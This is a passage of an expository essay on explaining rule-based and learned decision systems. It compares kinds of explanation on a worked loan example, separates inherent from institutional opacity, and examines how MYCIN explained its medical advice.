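# Explaining rule-based and learned decision systems: which barriers are inherent and which are institutional

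## Two kinds of decision system and five kinds of explanation

A decision system takes facts about a case and returns a decision or a score that determines one. Such systems are used to decide whether a bank grants a loan, whether a family qualifies for a benefit, or which tax return an inspector opens. Most of them today are software. Some apply rules that people wrote. Others apply a function that engineers fitted to records of past cases, and the most opaque of these are deep neural networks, in which millions of numbers together produce each result.

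People turned down by a rule-based or learned decision system tend to ask why, as may officials, inspectors and judges, and the answer is often poor. The barrier may be inherent in the system, or it may be institutional: the organization that runs the system may keep the rules secret, have lost its records or employ nobody who can read the code. Distinguishing the two requires defining both kinds of system and what counts as an explanation.

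### Who made the mapping, and what form it takes

A *rule-based system* decides by applying explicit if-then rules or formulas, usually ones that people wrote. A *learned system* uses a mapping from inputs to decisions that was produced by fitting to data. "Rule-based" describes the mapping's form and "learned" describes its origin, so a system can be both, although the two are commonly treated as opposites. All four combinations of form and origin exist.

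Benefit software is a clear example of a system that follows rules people wrote. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) cite a classification by Barocas and colleagues in which the simplest kind of automation only puts existing rules into code, with welfare eligibility as the example.

People can also write numbers instead of rules. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) mention chess programs that rate a position with a hand-made evaluation function, such as one with a fixed value for each type of piece, and do not learn from data. The German care allowance is a higher-stakes example. According to *Representation Fidelity* (2026), the assessment form rates a person's independence in areas such as mobility and personal hygiene on a four-point scale.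 People chose those areas by hand, and the official documentation explains little about how.

A learned decision tree reverses this, because its rules are readable but nobody wrote them. The fitting procedure finds the yes-or-no question that best separates, say, past borrowers who repaid from those who did not, then does the same inside each branch. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) think that all but the simplest rule-based AI systems probably get their rules from machine learning of some kind (*Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*). That can't be true of benefit software, whose rules come from legislation, but it is a useful warning against assuming that a person wrote a readable rule.

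Neural networks are the remaining combination, a system made of numbers that are fitted to data. The network that made the method well known, in 2012, had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Its makers trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and it beat the best previous error rate by about ten percentage points. These figures come from *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), written for the French data protection authority.

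A rule can also come partly from a person and partly from data. Berkouk and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to tell cats from giraffes. She knows giraffes have long necks, so she has the program measure the neck as a share of the body. In labelled photographs, she finds that the neck exceeds 30% in 97% of the giraffes and 5% of the cats, so she writes "if above 30%, giraffe; otherwise, cat". The idea of measuring necks is hers, and the 30% comes from the data. Many real rules were made this way, but their wording doesn't show it.

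Legal definitions divide systems differently again, so whether a system legally counts as AI is a poor guide to how well anyone can explain it. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a program that draws inferences from knowledge encoded by medical experts counts as AI even though it learned nothing from data, while software that only executes fixed rules programmed by people does not.

### One loan, two systems

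Suppose a bank considers three things about a loan applicant: her debt-to-income ratio, her years in her present job, and whether she has a guarantor. She pays 900 of her 2,400 monthly income towards debt, a ratio of 0.375. She has been in her job for 3 years and has no guarantor.

The bank might use a rule list, which its software reads from the top, stopping at the first rule that applies:

- R1: if there is a guarantor, accept.
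- R2: if the ratio is above 0.35 and the applicant has under 5 years in the job, refuse.
- R3: otherwise, accept.

R1 does not apply to her. R2 does, and the bank refuses.

Or it might use a small neural network. Write x1 for the ratio, x2 for the years divided by 10, and x3 for the guarantor (1 if there is one, 0 if not). The network computes two intermediate quantities and a score:

h1 = max(0, 8·x1 − 2·x2 − 2)

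h2 = max(0, 1 − 2·x2 − x3)

score = h1 + h2 − 0.5

The bank refuses if the score is above 0. The "max(0, …)" turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; without it, the three lines would reduce to a single weighted sum. For this applicant, x1 = 0.375, x2 = 0.3 and x3 = 0. That makes h1 = 3 − 0.6 − 2 = 0.4 and h2 = 1 − 0.6 − 0 = 0.4, so the score is 0.3 and the bank refuses again.

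Training, rather than anyone at the bank, sets the numbers in those formulas. Engineers choose the layout, here three inputs, two intermediate units and one score, which leaves eleven numbers to be set (two are zero in this example and so do not appear above). Training starts from random values, runs a past loan through the network, compares the score with the known outcome, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for many loans, and the engineers then test the result on loans they held back. Real training would give values like 7.93 where this example uses 8 to keep the arithmetic short. People still decide what the network learns from. A network trained on whether borrowers repaid predicts default, while one trained on what loan officers decided at the time imitates those officers.

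h1 and h2 have no names. R2 speaks of a ratio and of years because somebody at the bank thought that those mattered, whereas h1 is just a combination of inputs that, together with h2, brought the error down. One can look at the formulas and supply a gloss. h1 rises with debt and falls with time in the job, so perhaps it is "debt strain"; h2 is above zero only for people with under 5 years in the job and no guarantor. But the gloss comes from the reader, after the fact, and no step of the training depended on it. Reading formulas by eye is also no method for a network with 60 million parameters. Berkouk and colleagues locate the difficulty here: one can write out a network's computation as a very long series of elementary operations, but the series has no direct relation to anything its developers had in mind.

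### Five explanations of one refusal

A *trace* is the record of the steps a system took to reach one decision. The rule list's trace is "no guarantor, so R1 does not apply; 0.375 is above 0.35 and 3 is below 5, so R2 applies; refuse". The network's trace is the arithmetic above. Both traces are complete, and both are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the decision, but only the rule list's trace sounds like an answer to why the system decided as it did.

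A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about the case that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, looks for the smallest such sets, since any fact they leave out was irrelevant. Under either system, this applicant's sufficient reason is all three facts in her file, because changing any one of them alone could get her accepted.

This explanation becomes more informative when it can use ranges instead of exact facts, as in what Darwiche calls a general reason. Under the rule list, having no guarantor, a ratio above 0.35 and under 5 years in the job is enough for refusal. Under the network, the limit for the ratio depends on the years in the job, and vice versa. Given no guarantor, a ratio above 0.3375 is enough to refuse anyone with 3 years or less, and under 3.75 years is enough to refuse anyone with a ratio of 0.375 or more.

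Sufficient reasons can also show that two systems accept the same applicant on different grounds. If the applicant had a guarantor, both systems would accept her. The guarantor alone is a sufficient reason under the rule list, but not under the network. For example, someone with a guarantor, 3 years in the job and a ratio of 0.5 scores 0.9 under the network, and the bank refuses them.

A *counterfactual explanation* states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as something that institutions could give to everyone, and their own illustration is a refused loan that a higher income would have secured. In the present case there are three single changes to choose from:

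| Change, all else equal | Rule list accepts at | Network accepts at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly debt payments (now 900) | 840 or less | 810 or less |
| Years in the job (now 3) | 5 or more | 3.75 or more |
| Guarantor (now none) | one guarantor | one guarantor |

Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change that would alter the decision, but they admit that the smallest is not always the most useful and that several may be better than one. Under the network, the applicant could change the decision by cutting her payments by 90 a month or by waiting nine months. Which change is "smaller" depends on her life, and no formula can determine it. The counterfactual also holds all else equal, but a person who spends two years paying down debt has by then spent two more years in her job.

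A *feature attribution* divides a model's score among the inputs, one number for each. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model estimates the risk of default on a loan. The average score is 0.4. For one applicant, low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives 0.8 and a refusal. For the loan network, an attribution would consist of three numbers that add up to the difference between the applicant's score of 0.3 and that of a chosen reference applicant. Attributions are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them afterwards, typically by varying the inputs and observing the score. They rank the inputs but contain no thresholds, so an applicant can't work out from "recent defaults, 0.3" how many fewer defaults would have been enough.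 The rule list has no score to divide, unless one codes refusal as 1 and acceptance as 0.

The remaining kind of explanation is *justification*, the reason why a rule or criterion is good or lawful. The trace shows that R2 sets the threshold at 0.35, but not why it isn't 0.40 or why a bank should count a short time in a job against anyone. The reason might be a study of past defaults, a regulator's guidance or an old habit of the credit department, and R2 would be the same in each case. For the network, a partial justification is that its weights made the fewest errors on past loans. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) would class this as epistemic justification, which concerns whether the output is reliable, and would also require moral justification, which concerns fairness and legitimacy. On that account, both kinds apply to the use of a model across everyone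 it might assess, not to a single refusal.

Writers disagree about how closely a justification must follow the actual decision process. Tim Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), adopts a definition in which a justification says why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which starts from legal practice, treats the explanation as part of the justification. The legal view looks safer where institutions make decisions about people, because a bank that is allowed to defend a refusal on grounds that played no role in it can defend almost any refusal.

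The five kinds of explanation also draw on different material. A trace needs the system's *internals*: the rules and source code, or the network's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes, like h1 and h2). Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals depend only on which inputs lead to which decisions, which is why Darwiche can treat a decision tree and a neural network alike, as functions from cases to classes. Justifications have to be sought outside the system, in statutes, committee minutes and validation studies, or from the people who made the choice.

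### Who needs which

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define a model as explainable only in relation to a particular audience. Four audiences matter most for decisions about people.

The *decision subject* is the person about whom the system decides. Wachter and colleagues give her three aims: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to get a different one next time. Counterfactuals serve the last aim well. To contest a decision, she first needs the inputs and the trace, because the most common thing she can check for herself is whether the bank got her facts right. Challenges on other grounds are harder. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) sorts the possible grounds into four levels and argues that the usual explanations, even combined with human intuition, reach only the two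 lowest. They can expose an error somewhere near her case without showing that her own decision was wrong. Some other evidence, such as disagreement about her between comparable models, supports a challenge better. In the loan example, with payments of 825 a month, the rule list accepts her and the network refuses her. If both systems had equally good records, this disagreement would give her a decent argument that an explanation of either system alone could not provide.

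Kolářová and Schmude add that decision subjects need justifications, since they want to know whether a refusal was right as well as how it came about. They argue this in a position paper, but the point is hard to dispute in the loan case. An applicant who thinks that time in a job should not count can accept the trace as accurate and still object to the rule.

A *caseworker* sits between the system and the subject and often has to sign the decision. Sufficient reasons suit this job because they show which facts to verify. If those facts hold, nothing else in the file could have changed the result. The caseworker also needs an explanation to pass on to the subject. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists staff who must relay meaningful information to the person affected as a separate audience. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed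 Explainable AI*, would also give caseworkers information about their own legal liability. Professionals also ask for information outside the five kinds of explanation. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), one doctor wanted to know what other clinicians were deciding, to avoid working against them. We can only guess whether loan officers want similar information.

An *auditor* checks, over many cases, that the system did what its operator says it did. This requires traces and enough context to rerun them. *HADA* (2025), a design for supervising automated decisions in a bank, gives the audit manager read-only access to the full decision path, the model version and the feature values. The version matters because retraining changes the weights, so the same applicant may get a different score. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) frames the auditor's question as whether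 one can reconstruct what a system did without privileged access from the vendor. Attributions are more useful to the auditor than to the applicant. Tajouri and colleagues describe averaging their absolute values over thousands of cases, which shows which inputs affect a model's output most overall. If the auditor finds an input that should not count, they then need the justification for using it.

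A *court* asks mainly about justification. Reed and colleagues argue that legal questions about what happened and why are really questions about what ought to have happened. A doctor's wrong diagnosis does not prove fault by itself, so the court examines what she considered and ignored, and compares that with what a competent doctor would have done. For the loan, the court would ask whether the bank was entitled to use R2, and the trace would be evidence that the bank did use it. Counterfactuals help less. Mansi and colleagues cite research in which judges did not find them intuitive, which is unsurprising because the fact that payments of 840 a month would have been low enough has no bearing on whether R2's threshold is lawful.

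All of this depends on someone having kept the records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded, but that even a perfect record does not create a right to contest anything.

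## How to tell an inherent barrier from an institutional one

*Opacity* is a person's inability to know how or why a system made its decision. The term covers a secret rule, source code that the applicant can't read, and a network that nobody can explain.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) gives the best-known division of opacity, into deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how machine-learning algorithms compute at scale and how people reason. John Danaher's summary of the paper, *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), pairs each with a remedy. For secrecy, legislators can change the laws that protect it or appoint auditors to inspect systems on the public's behalf. For illiteracy, schools can teach programming and specialist journalists can explain the technology. For the mismatch,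 Danaher sees no remedy except redesigning the system.

The mismatch is the most obvious candidate for an inherent barrier, but Danaher applies it both to algorithms that learn from enormous datasets and to ordinary software that large teams have assembled from older code until even experts struggle to follow it. Because people wrote every line of that software, better habits would have kept more of it readable, but no change of habits would make the weights of a large neural network more readable.

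*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is *shallow* when the people affected don't know how a system reached its output but the institution using it could find out. It is *standard* when the experts don't know either, even after research, which Müller considers specific to machine learning. It is *deep* when nobody could possibly know. Müller's examples of deep opacity concern data. Nobody can say everything a dataset might reveal about a person, because a future method, or a combination with a second dataset, may reveal something that present methods can't. That is a real limit, but it doesn't prevent anyone from explaining a refusal that a fixed model has already produced.

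Müller's scheme has no separate category for technical illiteracy. If the applicant can't read the code and the bank can, the opacity is shallow. But a bank that bought its software from a vendor and employs no programmers may be no more able to read the code than the applicant, even though any competent outsider could read it in an afternoon.

Neither scheme specifies what a person must know before a system stops being opaque to her. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she cannot know them all.

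Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, split "does not know" into two possible failures. A person may lack access to the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them as it produces them, or she may have access but be unable to *survey* them, meaning check them all in the time available. Their final wording joins the two conditions with "and", but their discussion treats either failure as enough. They describe the steps as belonging to a "justification", meaning whatever entitles someone to believe a result. A justification in this sense is close to a trace, and quite different from a reason why a rule is good or lawful.

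By this standard, the small loan network is transparent to anyone who has the formulas, since checking its arithmetic takes about a minute. But the 2012 image-recognition network has 60 million parameters. Even using each parameter only once, a person doing one multiplication a second without sleeping would need nearly two years to check its result for a single photograph.

Someone who spent two years checking the computations would confirm the arithmetic but still couldn't say what the intermediate numbers stood for. Beisbart (2021) argues that it is too narrow to define opacity as having too many computations to check. He prefers to start from a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. That suits decision systems better, since a refused applicant rarely doubts the bank's arithmetic.

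Humphreys is still right to define opacity relative to a particular person at a particular time. The time matters because opacity can end. Humphreys accepts that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, those simulations would no longer be opaque. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that opacity comes in degrees, which depend closely on how modellers work.

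### The removal test

A barrier is inherent if it would remain after all the institutional ones were removed. The explainer would then have full access to the system, including its internals, training data and records. They would also have the best skill available anywhere and no duty of secrecy.

The test only works on a specific question. Someone studying a network may easily find a counterfactual for one applicant but have no idea what a quantity like h1 means, so "is this network explainable?" has no single answer. The test must also assume a human explainer with today's tools. Humphreys criticizes "in principle" arguments that assume a computer can calculate everything instantly. An explainer with unlimited memory and speed could survey any network, so assuming one would remove part of the barrier the test is meant to examine.

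| Obstacle | By cause | By who is in the dark | By the removal test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bank won't disclose its rule | Secrecy | Shallow | Institutional |
| The applicant can't read the code, but the bank can | Illiteracy | Shallow | Institutional |
| Nobody at the bank can read the code, but outsiders could | Illiteracy | No clear place | Institutional |
| No expert can say what the network's steps mean | Mismatch | Standard | Inherent |

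A barrier that remains after the test can come from the task, the type of model, the particular model someone chose, or the methods available at the time.

In some tasks, decisions are hard to explain whoever makes them. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on illnesses and layoffs that no lender has on file, so neither a network nor a loan officer can fully explain why one borrower will default and a similar one won't. The philosopher Robbins argues for a more general limit. He says explanations are useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, in which case we could use standard automation instead of machine learning. This is too strong for lending, because a bank can know that debt and time in a job are acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves, and it wants to learn those weights from the data. The argument fits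 better where people can't list the considerations, as when they recognize a face.

The type of model adds its own limits. One is that a neural network's intermediate quantities, like h1, have no names. Size and shape matter too. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, list four properties that make a model easier to follow:

- It is linear, so that equal changes in an input always change the output equally.
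- It is monotonic, so that raising an input never pushes the output up in one place and down in another.
- It is continuous, without sudden jumps.
- It has few variables.

Linearity is the only property the loan network's score lacks, so a reader can still work it out with a pencil. A network that processes photographs has many thousands of inputs, and a person cannot hold their interactions in mind. A person couldn't hold ten thousand interlocking rules in mind either, so this limit also applies to rule lists.

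A barrier can also come from the particular model. A bank that uses a model with 60 million parameters where eleven would do creates a barrier that neither lending nor neural networks in general require. Other barriers come from the limits of current methods. Nobody can completely read a large network now, but somebody may learn how.

It is debatable whether the last two sorts of limit are inherent. They pass the test for being inherent, because full access, skill and openness don't remove them. Yet a bank can replace its model and researchers can improve their methods, so both limits also look like things people could change. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, warn, however, that in some cases, including some in medicine, an interpretable model may be less accurate. How often that happens is an empirical question, and in some applications simpler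 models do well enough.

The two also differ in whom they can help. If the bank switches from the network to the rule list in June, it can explain its refusals from June onwards. It still can't explain why it refused the woman in March, because the rule list played no part in her case. A better method for reading networks could help her, provided the bank kept the network's weights and her inputs. So it seems best to count both limits as inherent only for a specific model on a specific date, though this doesn't excuse whoever chose the model.

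### Three cases

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debt-to-income ratio, minus 0.02 for each year in the job, is above 0.30, and keeps this formula secret. The applicant scores 0.375 − 0.06 = 0.315, and the bank refuses her without giving a reason. Once the bank discloses the formula, she can trace the calculation herself and work out that she would have got the loan with payments of 864 a month or less. The only thing left to explain is why the bank chose 0.02 and 0.30, and she can ask the people who chose them. The secrecy had denied her any explanation, but the barrier was entirely institutional because disclosing the formula removed it.

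The bank might answer that applicants would "game" a published formula. Selbst and Barocas observe that this worry arises with any fixed procedure, automated or not. They also doubt that "gaming" is the right word when people actually change what the system is meant to measure. For example, an applicant who pays off a loan to get under the limit has less debt.

Next, suppose the bank uses a large *open-weight* network, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Secrecy about the weights is then actually gone, and the best researchers in the world can study them. They can obtain a complete trace of the applicant's refusal, but they can't read it. They can still find counterfactuals for her by changing her inputs and running the network again. The inherent barrier is therefore to understanding what the steps mean, and researchers can learn a good deal about the decision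 without that. An institutional barrier may also remain, because the developer may have kept the training data private, and explaining how the network came to treat a short time in a job as a bad sign may require that data.

Finally, suppose the bank uses the rule list and publishes it, but nobody there knows where the 0.35 in R2 came from. The employee who picked it left years ago, and nobody wrote down the reason. The bank can trace each decision through the rules but can't justify that number. Access, skill and openness can't recover the reason, so the test as stated would classify the barrier as inherent. That is the wrong result, because a one-page memo would have prevented the problem. The test should therefore give the explainer whatever the organization could have recorded at the time, not only what it did record. With this correction, the barrier is institutional, though it may well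 be permanent. By contrast, the unreadable network's barrier is inherent today, but a better method might remove it next year.

### Objections

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, would reject the inherent category almost entirely. He argues that people build a system for some purpose and decide that it is good enough for that purpose before they use it. They can therefore explain its goals, how and why they designed it that way, and how it performs in tests and in the world. If they can't, he attributes this to a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", or to the power they hold over the people affected. One of his examples is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because good clothes correlate with income. Since clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, Kroll expects a proper validation to lead the lender to reject the model, without anyone having to interpret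 its weights.

Much of this is right, and it means that several obstacles are institutional. For example, a bank may be unable to reproduce a decision. Computers are deterministic, as Kroll points out, so a bank that stores the inputs, the model version and any random numbers can run the case again. He calls it malpractice to build a system that isn't reproducible when it should be. Durán and Formanek report a similar view from Julian Newman, who treats opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering. They reply that good engineering also produces some opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level of a system from people working at another.

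But Kroll explains the system, whereas the applicant asked why she was refused. He concedes that the mechanisms of learning techniques are generally hard to understand, and he wants policy to require documented assumptions and tests rather than an explanation of each output. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, finds the same gap in constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow a written list of principles. The public can read and debate the principles, but the reasoning behind a particular output often remains inscrutable.

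In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán proposes justifying algorithms by their reliability instead of by showing their internals, but this leaves the applicant in much the same position. If the network was right about 95 of every 100 past borrowers, she has some reason to think it was right about her, but she can't tell whether she is one of the five it gets wrong. A regulator deciding whether banks may use the network could reasonably be satisfied with that figure.

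Selbst and Barocas raise nearly the opposite problem, that a system can be fully disclosed and still baffle people. They distinguish *inscrutable* rules, which are too numerous and entangled to follow, from *nonintuitive* ones, which people can follow but can't make sense of. Suppose a fitting procedure added a rule to the bank's list that refuses applicants who fill in the form in capital letters. A refused applicant could read the one-line trace and know exactly what the bank did, but still feel that she had learned nothing.

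She lacks a justification, and the removal test has to cover that separately. Part of the barrier may be inherent in the task, because perhaps nobody knows why people who write in capitals default more often. Insisting on causes instead of correlations might not help, since Selbst and Barocas point out that the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. They want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they considered and dropped. This record can't make the capital-letters rule intuitive, but it could help a regulator judge whether the bank took enough care before relying on the rule.

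Another objection is that all this holds machines to a higher standard than people, as Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 (cited in Müller). A loan officer who rejects an applicant gives a reason or two, not an account of what happened in his brain. That reason may not be the real one, because people often misjudge their own motives, and an applicant's tidy appearance can sway an officer within seconds. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber makes the related point that people's minds are often opaque in Humphreys' sense, both to others and to themselves.

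The removal test partly supports this. Even the best neuroscientist, with full access to the officer's brain, couldn't trace his refusal through it. So an inherent barrier can't by itself disqualify a decision-maker, or nobody could decide anything. But networks and officers are hard to explain in different ways. The bank can rerun a network with one input changed, but it can't do the same with an officer, because he remembers his earlier answer. On the other hand, a manager can ask the officer what he was trying to achieve, confront him with an earlier case, and hold him to his stated reason next time.

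The double-standard argument also counts mainly against demands to see a system's internals. It does not excuse a bank that withholds its justification, since we routinely expect people in official positions to justify their decisions. Müller thinks we want some degree of justification from people and machines alike, not full transparency, and that we rightly want more justification when the stakes are high.

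William Clancey, who worked on the rule-based medical program MYCIN and published an analysis of its rules in 1983, later cast doubt on the word "inherent". In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that "glass box design" is not an inherent property of a system, but a relation between the design and the practices of a community. For example, R1, "If there is a guarantor, accept", looks clear, but a newcomer wouldn't know, as an experienced loan officer would, whether a retired parent counts as a guarantor and which documents prove it.

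If Clancey is right, no system is a glass box on its own, and whether a barrier is inherent also depends on both the system and the most capable people available at the time. The distinction is still useful, because the bank can train the newcomer to apply R1, but no training available today would enable her to read a network of 60 million parameters.

Clancey also changed his mind about justification, which he and his colleagues had once thought of as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he thought that people could find any number of rationalizations for or against a rule, and he preferred a *design rationale*, which records what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it. For R2, the rationale might be that the old limit of 0.40 let through too many borrowers who had just changed jobs, which nobody could work out later from the current limit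 of 0.35.

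## What a rule-based system can explain, and what its rules leave out

The rules that prompted these second thoughts about justification belonged to MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Specialists supplied its if-then rules, and from early on its developers wanted it to explain its advice to doctors. MYCIN therefore gives a fair idea of how much a rule-based system can explain when its developers have tried hard.

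### How MYCIN answered "why"

Unlike the loan software, which reads down its list, MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. It looked for rules that could settle the goal, then for the facts those rules required. *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter by the developers, describes a whole consultation as the attempt to apply one rule, number 092, under which MYCIN lists the suitable drugs and chooses the best if some organism needs treatment.

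To apply rule 092, MYCIN had to establish whether any organism needed treatment. Rule 090 could establish this, but only after the program had determined whether the organism was "significant", meaning a real cause of disease. Rule 038 was one of several rules that helped determine significance. Under it, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule could work out which part of the body a sample came from, so the program prompted the doctor for that information.

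MYCIN asked the doctor for laboratory results and tried to infer them only if the doctor didn't know. For things that doctors have to infer, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first. In both cases, each question came from a rule that MYCIN was using to pursue a goal.

The program stored this chain as it ran, and the doctor could move through it with two commands. WHY moved up from a question to the rule that used the answer and to that rule's goal, while HOW moved down from a conclusion to the rules or answers that had produced it. In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), the doctor asks how MYCIN established that an organism can grow with or without oxygen, and MYCIN displays rule 027. When she asks how it established the organism's gram stain, a standard test for classifying bacteria, it replies "You said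 so" and gives the number of the question. MYCIN also recorded which rules had failed and on which condition, so she could ask why it had not reached a different conclusion.

The WHY and HOW commands grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an early command called RULE displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team had the program translate the rule into English, and Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. The group later surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a program of this kind.

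Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reprints a longer exchange about a patient called J. Smith, who has meningitis. Question 23 is whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weak. The doctor types WHY three times, and each time the program moves up one rule:

| Rule | If | Then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 343 | the patient is not a compromised host | the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed |
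| 395 | the patient is not immunosuppressed | the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| 543 | the infection is bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids | the cause may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1) |

The numbers in rule 543 are *certainty factors*, which range from −1 to 1 and indicate how strongly a rule supports its conclusion. By the third WHY, the doctor can see that a question about the patient's general defences bears on which bacteria to treat. The program also lists the conditions of rule 543 that it has already established.

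She answers no. From that one answer, MYCIN concludes that the patient is not immunosuppressed and has not received steroids, so rule 543 doesn't apply. After the consultation, she can trace this reasoning by asking whether MYCIN considered steroids. It names rule 543 and the condition that failed, and further questions lead her to rule 395 and then to question 23. If she knows that the patient does take steroids, she can tell that her own answer was wrong.

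The bank's rule list could support the same commands. If the software asked how many years the applicant had been in her job, WHY would display R2 and show that the system had already established that she had no guarantor and a ratio of 0.375, but had not yet determined whether "under 5 years" was true.

But WHY could explain only the purpose of a question, so a doctor who wanted to know why steroids make E. coli more likely got that same explanation. Rules 343 and 395 are also rather puzzling without some background that doesn't appear on the screen. Steroids suppress the immune system, so a "no" to the broad question also answers the narrower ones, and the system doesn't need to ask them.

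### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

The gap became obvious when Clancey reused MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. One rule reads, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The program could quote the rule and apply it correctly, but it didn't contain the reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline collects in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth.

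A doctor who knows that the rule exists to prevent blackened teeth can judge when to break it, because an infection might kill the child. MYCIN couldn't weigh those two harms against each other. Similarly, if R2 exists because firms lay off their newest employees first, a loan officer who knows this could sensibly make an exception for a judge appointed for life three years ago. An officer who knows only R2 has no basis for treating her differently from anyone else who has spent three years in a job.

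Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three layers. *Support* is the justification for a rule. Rule 543 is justified because steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. *Structure* is the set of categories that connect rules. For example, steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defenses against infection, and the three organisms in the rule are all gram-negative rods. *Strategy* is the plan that orders goals and hypotheses, such as checking early for anything that widens the range of possible causes. MYCIN's rules reflected all of this knowledge without recording it, and the program did not even state that E. coli is a bacterium.

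Without these layers, people can misread a rule even when they have its full text. Rule 535 links alcoholism to two organisms and requires the patient to be over 17. The age condition is only there so that the program doesn't ask whether a child drinks, but it looks like a medical finding about age. The certainty factors are similarly misleading because they generally combine how likely an organism is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment, and nobody can separate the two by looking at "0.4".

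The order of MYCIN's questions was partly accidental. The people who wrote the rules chose the order of the conditions within each rule, so MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before it asked whether the meningitis was bacterial. A doctor could probably defend that order. But MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), an earlier version of the paper, calls this order "completely arbitrary". For example, the program would consider alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543.

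The order in which MYCIN tried its rules hardly affected the diagnosis. It tried every relevant rule, and when two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, it combined them as X + Y(1 − X), which gives the same result in either order. For strengths of 0.4 and 0.2, both 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 and 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 equal 0.52. But a student who followed the order of MYCIN's questions would be learning a routine that no doctor had designed.

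In the loan list, the order of the rules does change decisions. If R2 came before R1, the bank would refuse an applicant it now accepts, one with a guarantor, 3 years in the job and a ratio of 0.5. The trace shows the order in which the software tried the rules, but not whether anyone intended that order.

Clancey blamed the rule format itself, because its uniform if-then links left no place for this kind of knowledge. By the removal test, though, most of this barrier is institutional. The rules' authors could have written their reasons down elsewhere, and Clancey's group recovered many of them while rebuilding the rules for a successor program, NEOMYCIN, although this took many hours with the original authors.

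Some of the reasons may not have existed. Doctors often couldn't say why a rule they believed and followed was correct. Most of MYCIN's causal rules described complications of disease that are hard to express as bodily processes, and for some of these the best available reason is that doctors have seen the two things a rule links occur together. R2 may also rest on correlation alone, as the capital-letters rule does.

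Even where the mechanism is known, there is no natural place to stop explaining it. Explaining the tetracycline example soon leads to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey thought that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to a pattern they already know, in this case that drugs shouldn't do visible damage. False explanations can do this too. Medical students have long used the explanation that "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited the explanation, but it remains a good way to remember the rule.

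### Two ways of keeping the reasons

One repair is to generate the program from its reasons, so that they aren't lost. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, did this for a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows try an older version and ask questions aloud. The program could explain how it calculated something, but not why a step was sensible, such as why it recommended a temporary cut in the dose. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

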